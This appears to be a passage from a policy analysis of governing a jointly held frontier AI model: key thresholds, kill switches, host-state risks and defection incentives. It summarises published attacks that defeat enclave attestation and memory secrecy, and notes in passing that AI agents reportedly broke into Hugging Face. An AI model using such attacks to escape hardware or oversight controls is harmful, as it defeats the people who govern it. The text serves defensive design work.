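Besides losing a key by accident, a government may deliberately withhold approval. Aarne and Petrie examine this problem for flexHEGs, the proposed processors that enforce rules on AI chips. In their basic design, every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, but a smaller group of approvers can extend the current rules if the full group can't agree on new ones.

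Requiring unanimous approval protects each government from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the least cautious government block a new restriction. When the governments vote on whether to run a more capable model, unanimity lets the most cautious one block it. It would therefore make more sense for a treaty to set a threshold for each kind of decision than to require unanimity for all of them.

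Requiring a supermajority instead of unanimity would make changes easier, and governments could have different numbers of votes. But the majority could use the rules against one member, for example by slowing a type of chip that only that member uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs k of n votes, they put that number at n − k, but it is n − k + 1. For example, when a change needs six of nine votes, a state with three votes could still lose to the other six. Some governments might prefer not to have such vetoes if they feared that one powerful member would dominate but couldn't tell which. Smaller states could share a single approver's seat.

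Expiry makes everyone adopt new rules, as does a licence that requires recent firmware. Without either, a state could delay an update until the others had installed theirs, and then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, when faults are most likely, and longer ones as the software becomes more reliable.

But expiry also makes extortion possible. If every approver must sign the next update, any of them can threaten to withhold its signature and let all the chips lock when the current one expires. It could demand money, technology or concessions in an unrelated dispute. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running, because it would lose nothing by refusing to sign.

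Letting one approver extend the old rules would remove the hostage problem but allow another kind of cheating. Suppose all nine governments approve a stricter set of rules after discovering a danger. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old set and install it in a hidden data centre. The chips there would accept the extension because they cannot detect that a newer set exists.

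There are three remedies for this double signing, and the governments could combine them:

- **More signatures for an extension.** If five of nine must sign, one cheat isn't enough, but any five can now block an extension and hold the others hostage.
- **Remote checks.** Chips can report which rules they have installed and refuse to return to an older set. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in secret.
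- **Signing devices that keep count.** Each government's key would stay inside a protected device that numbers every signature and refuses to approve two sets of rules for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

One test of the first remedy is how many governments must sign both an update and an extension of the old rules before conflicting versions can exist. This overlap between groups of signers also limits conflicting licences. If u of n governments must sign an update and e must sign an extension, at least u + e − n must sign both. With nine governments, unanimous updates and majority extensions, at least five must sign both. If six can pass an update and three can extend the old rules, there may be no overlap, because the three governments that voted against the update could extend the old rules without breaking any promise.

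If an update needs signatures from six of the nine governments, an extension should therefore need at least four. Requiring four would make hostage-taking hard, since six governments would have to refuse to sign, but it would also let four governments keep an old model running against the wishes of the other five. Five is probably the better choice for the shared model. A majority could then keep the current version running during a disagreement, and the two versions could conflict only if at least two governments signed both.

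### Softer ways to fail

A baseline ruleset, the limited set of permissions described earlier, would let an outvoted government refuse the new rules and still do some work. Aarne and Petrie think this could make k-of-n voting more acceptable and might even remove the need for extensions. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be too difficult for early versions of the hardware.

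The governments could also use a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would face no surprise restrictions, because they could decline any update that didn't benefit them. But they could also decline security fixes, and the governments couldn't add a restriction if they found a new danger. A ratchet would suit a project that started with almost everything forbidden, perhaps after a serious accident, and then approved uses one by one. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make a permitted amount of computing dangerous.

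Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto and accepting the deadlock. On this view, research that could endanger everyone should stop if a major party objects. This is easier to defend if the veto covers only chips used to develop new models, so that the public can keep using approved ones.

Another approach is to lower the threshold when a disagreement lasts too long. The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation on which Forethought bases its proposal, did this in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the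 European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and the United States accepted a 40% cap on its share of the vote in the agreements that took effect in 1973. This is encouraging for weighted voting among allies, but the members were building a commercial satellite network, where a 60-day wait was unlikely to be dangerous.

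A falling threshold is also harder to build into a key than into a treaty. A key that requires six of nine shares still requires six after 60 days, so the governments would need a program that accepted fewer signatures after the deadline, and they would have to trust its clock. A government that expected to win under the lower threshold would also have little reason to compromise before the deadline. A falling threshold therefore seems more suitable for budgets and routine repairs than for releasing weights.

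Any lasting arrangement must also allow members to change the threshold. Forethought proposes replacing its first treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the United States held a separate part of the key, it would have to cooperate in any redistribution that reduced its power. The founders could agree on later voting shares in advance, but the United States could still refuse to cooperate, which could leave the old division of the key in place.

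### Starting with many, stopping with few

The number of governments needed to stop a model can be set separately from the number needed to start it. Forethought proposes giving leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, mainly to guard against an American takeover. If each leader could use a switch alone, one founder could halt the machines even though unlocking the weights would take six.

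A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken approval, but if any one of nine governments can stop the model, any of them might do so by mistake or to gain leverage. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, a wrongful stop would happen about once every 12 years. Requiring two governments to agree to a stop would reduce this to about once every 290 years, but the second might hesitate during a real emergency.

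Stop keys are also an attractive target. If each government's key has a 10% chance of being stolen, there is a 61% chance that at least one will be. A thief couldn't use a stolen key to copy the model but could use it to shut the model down, perhaps just before an attack that the model was meant to help defend against. The governments should therefore keep stop keys separate from decryption shares and make them easy to replace.

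The rule for restarting the model matters as much as the power to stop it. If six governments must approve a restart, then once one government stops the model, any four can keep it idle, even if none of those four would have stopped it themselves. If the model restarts automatically after an hour, a government that has found a real danger may not have time to convince the others. One workable compromise would be to let any government pause the model for 72 hours, after which it would resume unless four governments voted to keep it stopped. The government that called the pause would have to give its reasons, and would need a second government's signature to call another on the same grounds.

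## What can the state that hosts the machines do?

In the running example, the ninth state houses half of the computers. Whatever voting rule the nine governments agree on, that state could attack the hardware, seize the building, give legal orders to the companies involved, or cut off the electricity and the network.

| Power | What the host could gain | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | A secret, permanent copy of the weights | Guards and sensors close to the machines |
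| Seizure of the site | The building, the staff and any unlocked machines | Encryption, if the model is locked at the time |
| Legal orders | Obedience from operators and chip makers | Operators and suppliers in other countries |
| Denial of power or network | The ability to stop the model at that site | A second site |

Physical attack is the most serious, because the other governments can't undo it and may never find out about it.

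### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to protect cloud customers from malicious software and prying administrators. In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks by people who also had physical access to the server. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, described in SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Researchers from those two universities then extended the work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

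| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Attestation on Intel servers | Physical access; key extracted within 45 minutes | Second-hand electronics |
| TEE.fail | Attestation on newer Intel servers; secrecy on newer AMD ones | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

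Earlier research put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues say computer hobbyists could build their equipment. Choosing a small host state without advanced laboratories would therefore give the partners little protection.

WireTap and TEE.fail are especially dangerous for joint authorisation because they yield a key that can sign false reports. In the release procedure described earlier, each government checks a report from the enclave, then encrypts its contribution with the public key in that report. With a stolen signing key, the host could forge a report for a program running on an unprotected computer. The report would pass every check, and six governments would send the host the contributions it needed to unlock the weights.

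The GPU's separate report would not necessarily reveal the fraud. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running work without any enclave protection.

The host could buy a processor separately and attack it without touching the data centre. The governments should therefore keep a list of the individual processors at the site and reject reports from all others, as Chuang and colleagues also propose. The host would then have to attack one of the listed processors, which inspectors could guard.

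Even with sound attestation, if every server at the site held the same data key, the host could expose the model by defeating just one of them. Chuang and colleagues broke the confidentiality of Secret, a blockchain network whose enclaves all shared one master key, by attacking a single enclave.

### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results, but they say their products' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It says a memory-integrity setting on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel (2025) took the same position on physical attacks in its reply to TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

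AMD plans no remedy for TEE.fail, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and took the same view of a related attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. It made at least one exception in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, where it offers updates against an attack that needs physical access, although it considers that attack out of scope too.

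This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts to guard the building, but the nine governments want to use the same chips to restrain the building's owner. Newer research on attesting models often keeps the chip makers' assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, covers attackers who control the host machine's software but excludes attacks on the memory connections and physical swapping of GPUs.

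### Attacks that need only software

Two attacks published in 2026 don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one of them, Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and change the protected memory of AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. The researchers say it succeeds every time.

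The other attack defeats a safeguard against outdated firmware. AMD's chips produce a signing key by putting a secret seed through a hash function repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Since nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, an attacker who breaks version 10 can calculate the key for version 9 but not for version 11. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the seed from EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with this design. With the seed, they could sign a valid report for any firmware version.

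The governments therefore gain nothing by checking the firmware version on those chips, even if the report lists the latest update. They would have to exclude the whole generation of chips.

### Erasing the keys before the thief gets them

The tamper-responding enclosures described earlier would address the physical attacks, though they are still only a proposal for AI chips. In a typical design, a fine wire mesh lines the enclosure, and a small memory with its own battery holds the keys. If someone drills through the mesh or sensors detect unusual cold, a circuit erases the keys.

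An enclosure that erases its keys in 90% of attacks would not reliably keep the weights from the host state. The state needs only one copy, and with 22 attempts its chance of at least one success is 90%. The same erasure rate would be excellent protection for bank cards, because a thief who attacked ten enclosures would get the contents of only one on average.

If the governments stopped the model after the first unexplained erasure, the host would have to succeed on its first attempt, and its chance would fall to 10%. But the governments would have to distinguish attacks from faults. In the earlier example of a data centre with about 36 false alarms a year, the host could spread 22 attempts over a year and blame them on the equipment. The partners might notice that alarms had risen by more than half, but perhaps too late.

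The host could also practise on identical enclosures that contained no keys. The governments should therefore buy the whole production run and keep a record of every unit, including the broken ones.

### What capable models do to these estimates

AI models could reduce the time needed to find flaws in an enclave's software. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic's Mythos can exploit vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. OpenAI's agents likely broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that models can also attack real systems. Neither case measures how well a model can attack enclave firmware, so any specific estimate of how many days a model would need to do six months of an expert's work would be unfounded.

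Models that are good at reading code could help with attacks like the one on Milan. In a 2021 bulletin, AMD acknowledged the first flaw that Shen and Qin used, but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin had to study the firmware to work out what was wrong, and they reported a working attack to AMD in January 2026. Models might shorten the time between such a vague warning and a working attack. They would make less difference to the physical attacks, which are already cheap and mainly require access to the machine.

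The host may also be able to use the shared model itself to break into the enclave. A mandate to repair power-grid software could cover components that the enclave also uses, and a flaw the model finds in them might give the host a way in. The governments should exclude the enclave's own software from ordinary mandates. They could examine it in a separate project that sends every result to all nine governments at once.

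Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they can't repair all of them. The first code that an AMD security processor runs is built into the chip, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. Where an update is possible, six governments still have to review and approve it. Governments drafting an agreement would be prudent to assume that a host with a frontier model will find at least one serious flaw during the hardware's life.

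### Seizing a locked weapon

Governments have also had to protect nuclear weapons from seizure. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied forces operated some of the aircraft and missiles that would have carried them, so using those weapons required both an American code and allied equipment. If somebody seized a weapon, the lock had to hold only until American forces could recover or destroy it.

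Ukraine was a much larger test, because the owner of the codes could not simply recover the weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. *Proliferation and Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 strategic aircraft. But on 25 December 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018, *Denuclearization Again?*).

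Ukraine initially said it would seek operational control of the strategic weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In April 1992 it absorbed the missile units on its soil into its own army, according to Russia in Global Affairs. By mid-1993, many of these units had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, including some with physical custody of warheads, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The codes for the weapons remained in Moscow.

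Estimates of how long the codes would have protected the weapons differ. Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They were especially worried about roughly 500 bombs and air-launched cruise missiles. The Belfer Center says only that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme in "a relatively short time".

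These estimates measure different things, since breaking a code is only one part of running a nuclear force. Russia also had a reason to make the danger sound urgent while pressing Ukraine to give up the weapons. The officers' figure is therefore weak evidence about the locks, but both sources treat Ukraine's lack of control as a temporary obstacle that a capable state could overcome.

Ukraine also depended on Russia for maintenance. Russia in Global Affairs says that emergency work on the warheads had to be done at the manufacturer's site. Time reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers service its missiles, which the Russians feared were deteriorating. Even with the codes, Ukraine would have needed expertise and facilities to keep the arsenal working. It agreed to give up the weapons in 1994, and the last warheads left in 1996.

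The differences between a model and a warhead help the partners before the model is unlocked but hurt them afterwards. A state with enough time can take a warhead apart and build a new trigger around its nuclear material, but it can't do anything comparable with properly encrypted weights, which are useless without the key. If the ninth state seized a switched-off data centre and held only its own share of the key, it could not recover the model, even after decades, unless the encryption failed.

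Once the model is unlocked, however, the host can copy it. A state that extracts one set of weights can run it on as many machines as it has, whereas defeating the lock on a warhead gives it only that warhead. The partners also can't verify that the host has given up a model. Inspectors could count warheads as trains carried them out of Ukraine, but if the ninth state handed back every disk, it could still have a hidden copy. Unlike warheads, weights don't deteriorate without maintenance, although they may become obsolete.

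The partners' best protection against seizure is to keep the model locked whenever nobody needs it. They should also let leases lapse when a crisis begins, before soldiers reach the building.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A host state that can give orders to the operator may not need soldiers. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the country, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers.

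The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required a licence for foreign access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, but it cited laws on exporting civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

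Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written without access to the letter, identifies the Export Control Reform Act as its most likely legal basis. It points to the act's powers concerning weapons of mass destruction, whereas Bloomberg's account of the letter mentions intelligence. It describes the use of private letters as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

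The government was apparently responding to a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

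On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the exemption included the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic. According to DW, the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. The full restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, six times as long as the 72-hour pause suggested earlier for the nine governments.

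### What a joint key would have changed

A joint key would not have kept the service running, because it can stop a machine from using a model without enough approvals but can't make an operator serve anyone. If an American company ran the nine-state model at an American site, it would face the same penalties as Anthropic, even if the other eight governments had signed.

The key could have let the partners cut off American access too. An order against foreign nationals would exclude officials and engineers from all eight partners but let Americans keep using the model. If the partners had already unlocked it with a single release, the United States could continue alone. If six of the nine governments instead had to renew a 24-hour lease, the United States would need five partners to keep signing. If too few signed, the model would stop for everyone within a day. This would give the partners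 bargaining power, though it wouldn't restore their access.

The partners could regain access only at another site, where they would need an encrypted copy of the weights, enough chips and at least six key shares from outside the United States. If the United States held a separate, indispensable part of the key, as in the repaired version of Forethought's proposal, its refusal would stop every site in the world. That repair protects the United States from being outvoted, but it extends American law to machines in other countries.

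Orders to chip makers could have a similar reach. To check an AMD processor's reports, governments normally get its certificate from AMD's service, as Shen and Qin explain. The United States could order AMD to withhold certificates, or secretly order it to certify a false key. Storing certificates in advance would protect existing machines against withholding. False certification is harder to prevent, although a fixed list of approved processors and their keys would stop the host from adding a new processor. Joint chip designs, discussed above, address the deeper problem of flaws planted in the hardware.

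### Turning off the power

Cutting the electricity requires no skill and gives the host no copy of the model. It would stop the half of the project's computers that the ninth state hosts, along with any hospital service or network defence that relied on them. The host could therefore stop its half without meeting the treaty's threshold for stopping the model.

The host would find it harder to cut off only its partners. If it blocked their cables but kept the machines running, renewals could not get through and the model would stop when the lease expired. This protection disappears if the governments approve a fixed number of requests instead of a period of time, because the host could cut the cables and use up the remaining requests by itself. The partners should therefore combine any request limit with an expiry date.

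The sensors in tamper-responding enclosures need power even when the servers are off. A cautious design erases the keys before their battery runs out, so a long blackout would destroy every key at the site. The governments could recover if they had encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere and enough key shares, but they would have to inspect the machines before unlocking the model again.

### Where to put the machines

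More sites would protect the partners from a blackout or a hostile legal order but make theft more likely. Suppose each host has a 5% chance of shutting down its site in a given year and a 10% chance of stealing the weights, independently of the others. Going from one site to three reduces the chance of losing every site to shutdowns in the same year from 5% to 1 in 8,000, but raises the chance of at least one theft from 10% to 27%.

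The governments could get most of the benefit of several sites by keeping encrypted copies at all of them and unlocking the model at only one. If the first host interfered, they would let its lease lapse and start the model elsewhere. Forethought's division of the data centres between the United States and other founders would make this possible if each half had enough chips to run the model. But the reserve site's chips would have to stand idle or do work that the operator could interrupt.

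The basic design already keeps key shares abroad, and the partners could also keep part of the computation there. Secure multi-party computation is too slow for this, but they could split the model's layers between two countries. Each token would then need a round trip between the countries, so at the 70 milliseconds mentioned earlier, a single conversation could produce at most 14 tokens per second. This might be tolerable, because many conversations could run at once. The host could still try to train replacements for the missing layers.

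### Inspectors who live at the site

The enclave attacks exploit the fact that nobody trustworthy guards the machine. Resident inspectors would address this weakness, but occasional visits would not be enough. According to KU Leuven, an attacker with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and maintenance staff could provide that access. The inspectors would therefore have to accompany every repair and monitor the server rooms day and night.

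Inspecting the servers seems manageable. A site with 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If an inspector took five minutes to check the seals and serial numbers on each, a round would take 104 hours, or one day's work for 13 people. Cameras could cover the time between rounds, as long as the inspectors controlled the recordings. Intel notes that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control, so the inspectors could match each physical server to its entry on the approved list.

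The host could still expel the inspectors or lock them in a room. With a 24-hour lease, it might then have most of a day to work on the machines. The WireTap attack extracted a signing key in 45 minutes, and copying a 1,000-gigabyte model over a fast connection would take about 13 minutes more. To shorten the time available, a device under the inspectors' control could send the servers a signed message every few minutes, and the servers would erase their keys if the messages stopped. Broken equipment would sometimes trigger an erasure by mistake, but having to restart does far less harm than losing the model to theft.

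### Immunity for the site

A treaty could forbid the host state from entering the site, much as international law protects embassies, and require it to keep the site supplied. The 1947 agreement on the United Nations headquarters in New York makes the headquarters inviolable and commits American authorities to use their powers, when the organisation asks, to maintain services such as electricity and telephones. The nine governments could adopt similar terms that also cover network connections and replacement parts.

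Legal immunity for the building alone would not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension, because the order was addressed to a company and concerned access to its models. The immunity would also have to cover the operator, its staff and the member governments' use of the model, with an explicit exemption from export controls. An international organisation would be a safer operator than a company based in the host state. Suppliers outside the site would still have to obey their own governments' orders.

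Immunity depends on the host's willingness to respect it. In May 1980, the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran had violated its obligations towards the American embassy in Tehran, yet Iran held the hostages for about eight more months. A state that had copied the weights could appear to comply with a later ruling and still keep the copy. The treaty should therefore specify technical consequences that take effect before any court meets. If the host entered the site without permission or expelled an inspector, the leases there would end at once, and the governments would move the model to the reserve site.

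## What can a member do outside the arrangement?

A lock on one model doesn't stop a member from building, buying or downloading another. The ninth state may not need the joint model to search its neighbour's power grid if it can get something nearly as good elsewhere. It has four main routes:

| Route | What it needs | What the others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with knowledge from the project | Thousands of chips for weeks, researchers, data | Chip orders, electricity use, researchers who stop publishing |
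| Training on the joint model's answers | Saved answers, another model to train, about 100 chips | An unusual pattern of requests |
| Using chips without licences | Old, hidden or smuggled chips | Gaps in sales and shipping records |
| Adopting a rival model | A download or a contract, and chips to run it | Almost nothing, if it downloads the model |

### Building a second model

Engineers on a joint project learn which data and methods work and which expensive experiments fail. They take this knowledge home when their postings end, and cryptographic keys cannot stop them from using it. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) classes progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse.

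The state would still need computing power. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, although a few GPUs can run the finished model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier licensing example could do that in 17 days, and 1,000 of them could do it in about five and a half months. Experiments and failed runs would add to the computation needed, and matching a newer model would probably take more.

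Few people can advance the most capable models, so Barnett thinks other states might notice a government recruiting them for a secret programme. Recruitment would be a weaker warning sign among the nine members, because each already employs such people and has ordinary reasons to bring them home.

### Learning from the joint model's answers

A developer can train one model to imitate another's answers, a method called distillation, without holding the other model's weights. Suppose the joint model gives a million answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each, and the ninth state receives a ninth of them. It would collect a billion tokens in 18 days. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on those answers would take 100 chips about four hours.

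The copy would be best at the kinds of questions the state had asked and could be much weaker elsewhere. Each request would be legitimate, so the other governments would have to spot the plan from the pattern of requests. Narrow mandates would help, because a state that can ask only about repairing power grids collects few answers about anything else. But the other governments can't stop a member from saving answers it is entitled to use.

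### Chips without licences

Smuggled chips may leave no trace in financial or shipping records. Barnett also warns that states expecting restrictions might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. But a state needs only enough hidden chips for one training run, even if they are a small share of the total. It could also spread the run over several small sites. Internet providers could look for the traffic between the sites, but a skilled state might disguise it.

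When licensing began, almost all existing chips would be unlicensed, but their share of total computing power would fall quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total computing power grew at the same rate and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

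Better training methods would let a member do more with a hidden stock of chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after three years those chips could train a model that would need 27 times as many chips today.

### Adopting somebody else's model

Downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, is the cheapest route and the hardest to detect. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running it requires at least eight NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. Eight of these GPUs would be a small purchase for a government.

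Such a model might already be good enough for the ninth state's purpose. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a fix points to the flaw it repairs, but a state could use the same method on any grid software whose operators are slow to install updates.

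A contract for a closed model would probably give the state a stronger system, but the supplier would know about it and could end it. The supplier's government could also intervene, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5.

### How long the lock stays valuable

The lock on a particular version loses most of its value once members can get similar abilities elsewhere. If the joint model is about as good as the best commercial ones, the time by which open models lag behind closed ones is a first estimate of how long that will take.

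In a comparison published in May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The newest estimate is slightly shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

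How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies with the skill. Skill in attacking computer systems matters most for the ninth state's search, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in that skill. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

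These figures may be too low. *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. On this evidence, the lock on one version would keep most of its value for roughly three to eight months. A project that kept producing better versions could stay ahead for longer, but each new version would need its own lock.

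A state that trains its own model faces a different calculation. If the joint project used r times as much computing as the state can afford, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the state can match the original model after

log r ÷ log g years

The range of estimates that Barnett cites gives very different answers:

| Joint project's advantage in computing | Needs fall 3 times a year | Needs fall 60 times a year |
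|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 20 months |

If the state also multiplied its own computing power by 2.5 each year, it would close a hundredfold gap in 2.3 years at the slower rate. By then the project would presumably have a better model.

### Why these estimates may not apply

The rate of improvement is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that finds the first model to reach a given level of capability, then looks for later models that reached it with less computing. But models can differ in computing for many reasons besides this improvement. If two models released a month apart differed fivefold, a careless extrapolation would give a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

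Epoch AI's figures suggest that Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, took one-eleventh as much computing. However, Kimi K2.5 scores almost two points lower, and Epoch AI labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

A state with few chips may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible explanation, that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were building larger and larger systems. If so, a state with few chips might find methods that suit small runs if it looked for them.

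The lag of open models also reflects a competitive market in which developers can study one another's products. A joint project that published nothing and served only nine governments would be harder to imitate. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public record may understate how far ahead the leaders are. If the joint model could do AI research itself, a four-month lead might represent much more progress than it does today.

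The distribution of chips matters even more. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If a joint project held most of the world's chips, outsiders might not be able to catch up, and the lock could stay valuable for years. But it would bind the members unequally, because a member that controlled most of the chips could build a replacement model while its partners could not.

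The guarded model could also fall behind open models if six governments took months to approve each training run.

### Leaving slowly

An agreement is more useful if leaving takes time, even if every member can eventually leave. When chips enforce rules that no government can rewrite alone, a state can't abandon the rules immediately. It can start making unrestricted chips, but Aarne and Petrie argue that this gives the others a chance to react.

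Suppose the state needs 100,000 unrestricted chips and its factories make 10,000 a month. The other members have about nine months to respond if they discover production in the first month, but two if they discover it in the eighth. Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way.

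The other eight governments could use the time to withhold parts, end the departing state's access to the joint model and agree to loosen their own restrictions. Ending access becomes a weaker threat as open models catch up, because the departing state has less to lose.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether a state would want to break an agreement that limits AI development. It has two rival players, which could be states or blocs. If both keep the agreement, each receives a payoff of 1. If one secretly breaks it, the other abandons it on finding out, and they race. The model has three other quantities:

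- **W** is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- **p** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe, which gives both states 0.
- **q** is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins, if there is no catastrophe.

The loser also receives 0. The expected payoffs are therefore

first to break the agreement: W × (1 − p) × q

the other state: W × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

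Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if the first expression is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and the first state wins 75% of the time, its payoff is 1.125 × (1 − p). This falls below 1 when the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. Other values give these minimum risks:

| Value of winning | First state wins 50% | First state wins 75% | First state wins 90% |
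|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the agreement is stable as long as the first state's chance of winning is below 74%. They think fast detection could keep it below that level.

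They base their risk estimate on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double this because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could cause other disasters, such as a great-power war. But a government acts on its own estimate, and one that put the risk at 2% would break the agreement if it thought it had more than a 68% chance of winning.

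The appendix appears to misstate the level of risk above which even a certain winner should keep the agreement. It gives 1/W, where W is the value of winning, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/W. The two are equal only when W is 2. If W were 4, the agreement would count as stable at a risk of 30% under the published threshold, although a certain winner would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from breaking it and only 1 from keeping it.

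The same calculation applies to joining. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe would expect a payoff of 1.08 from staying out, so the weaker state would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08 to persuade it to join.

### Changing the assumptions

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction. If defeat were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the minimum risk in the main example would rise from 11% to 18%, because a state would lose less if its gamble failed.

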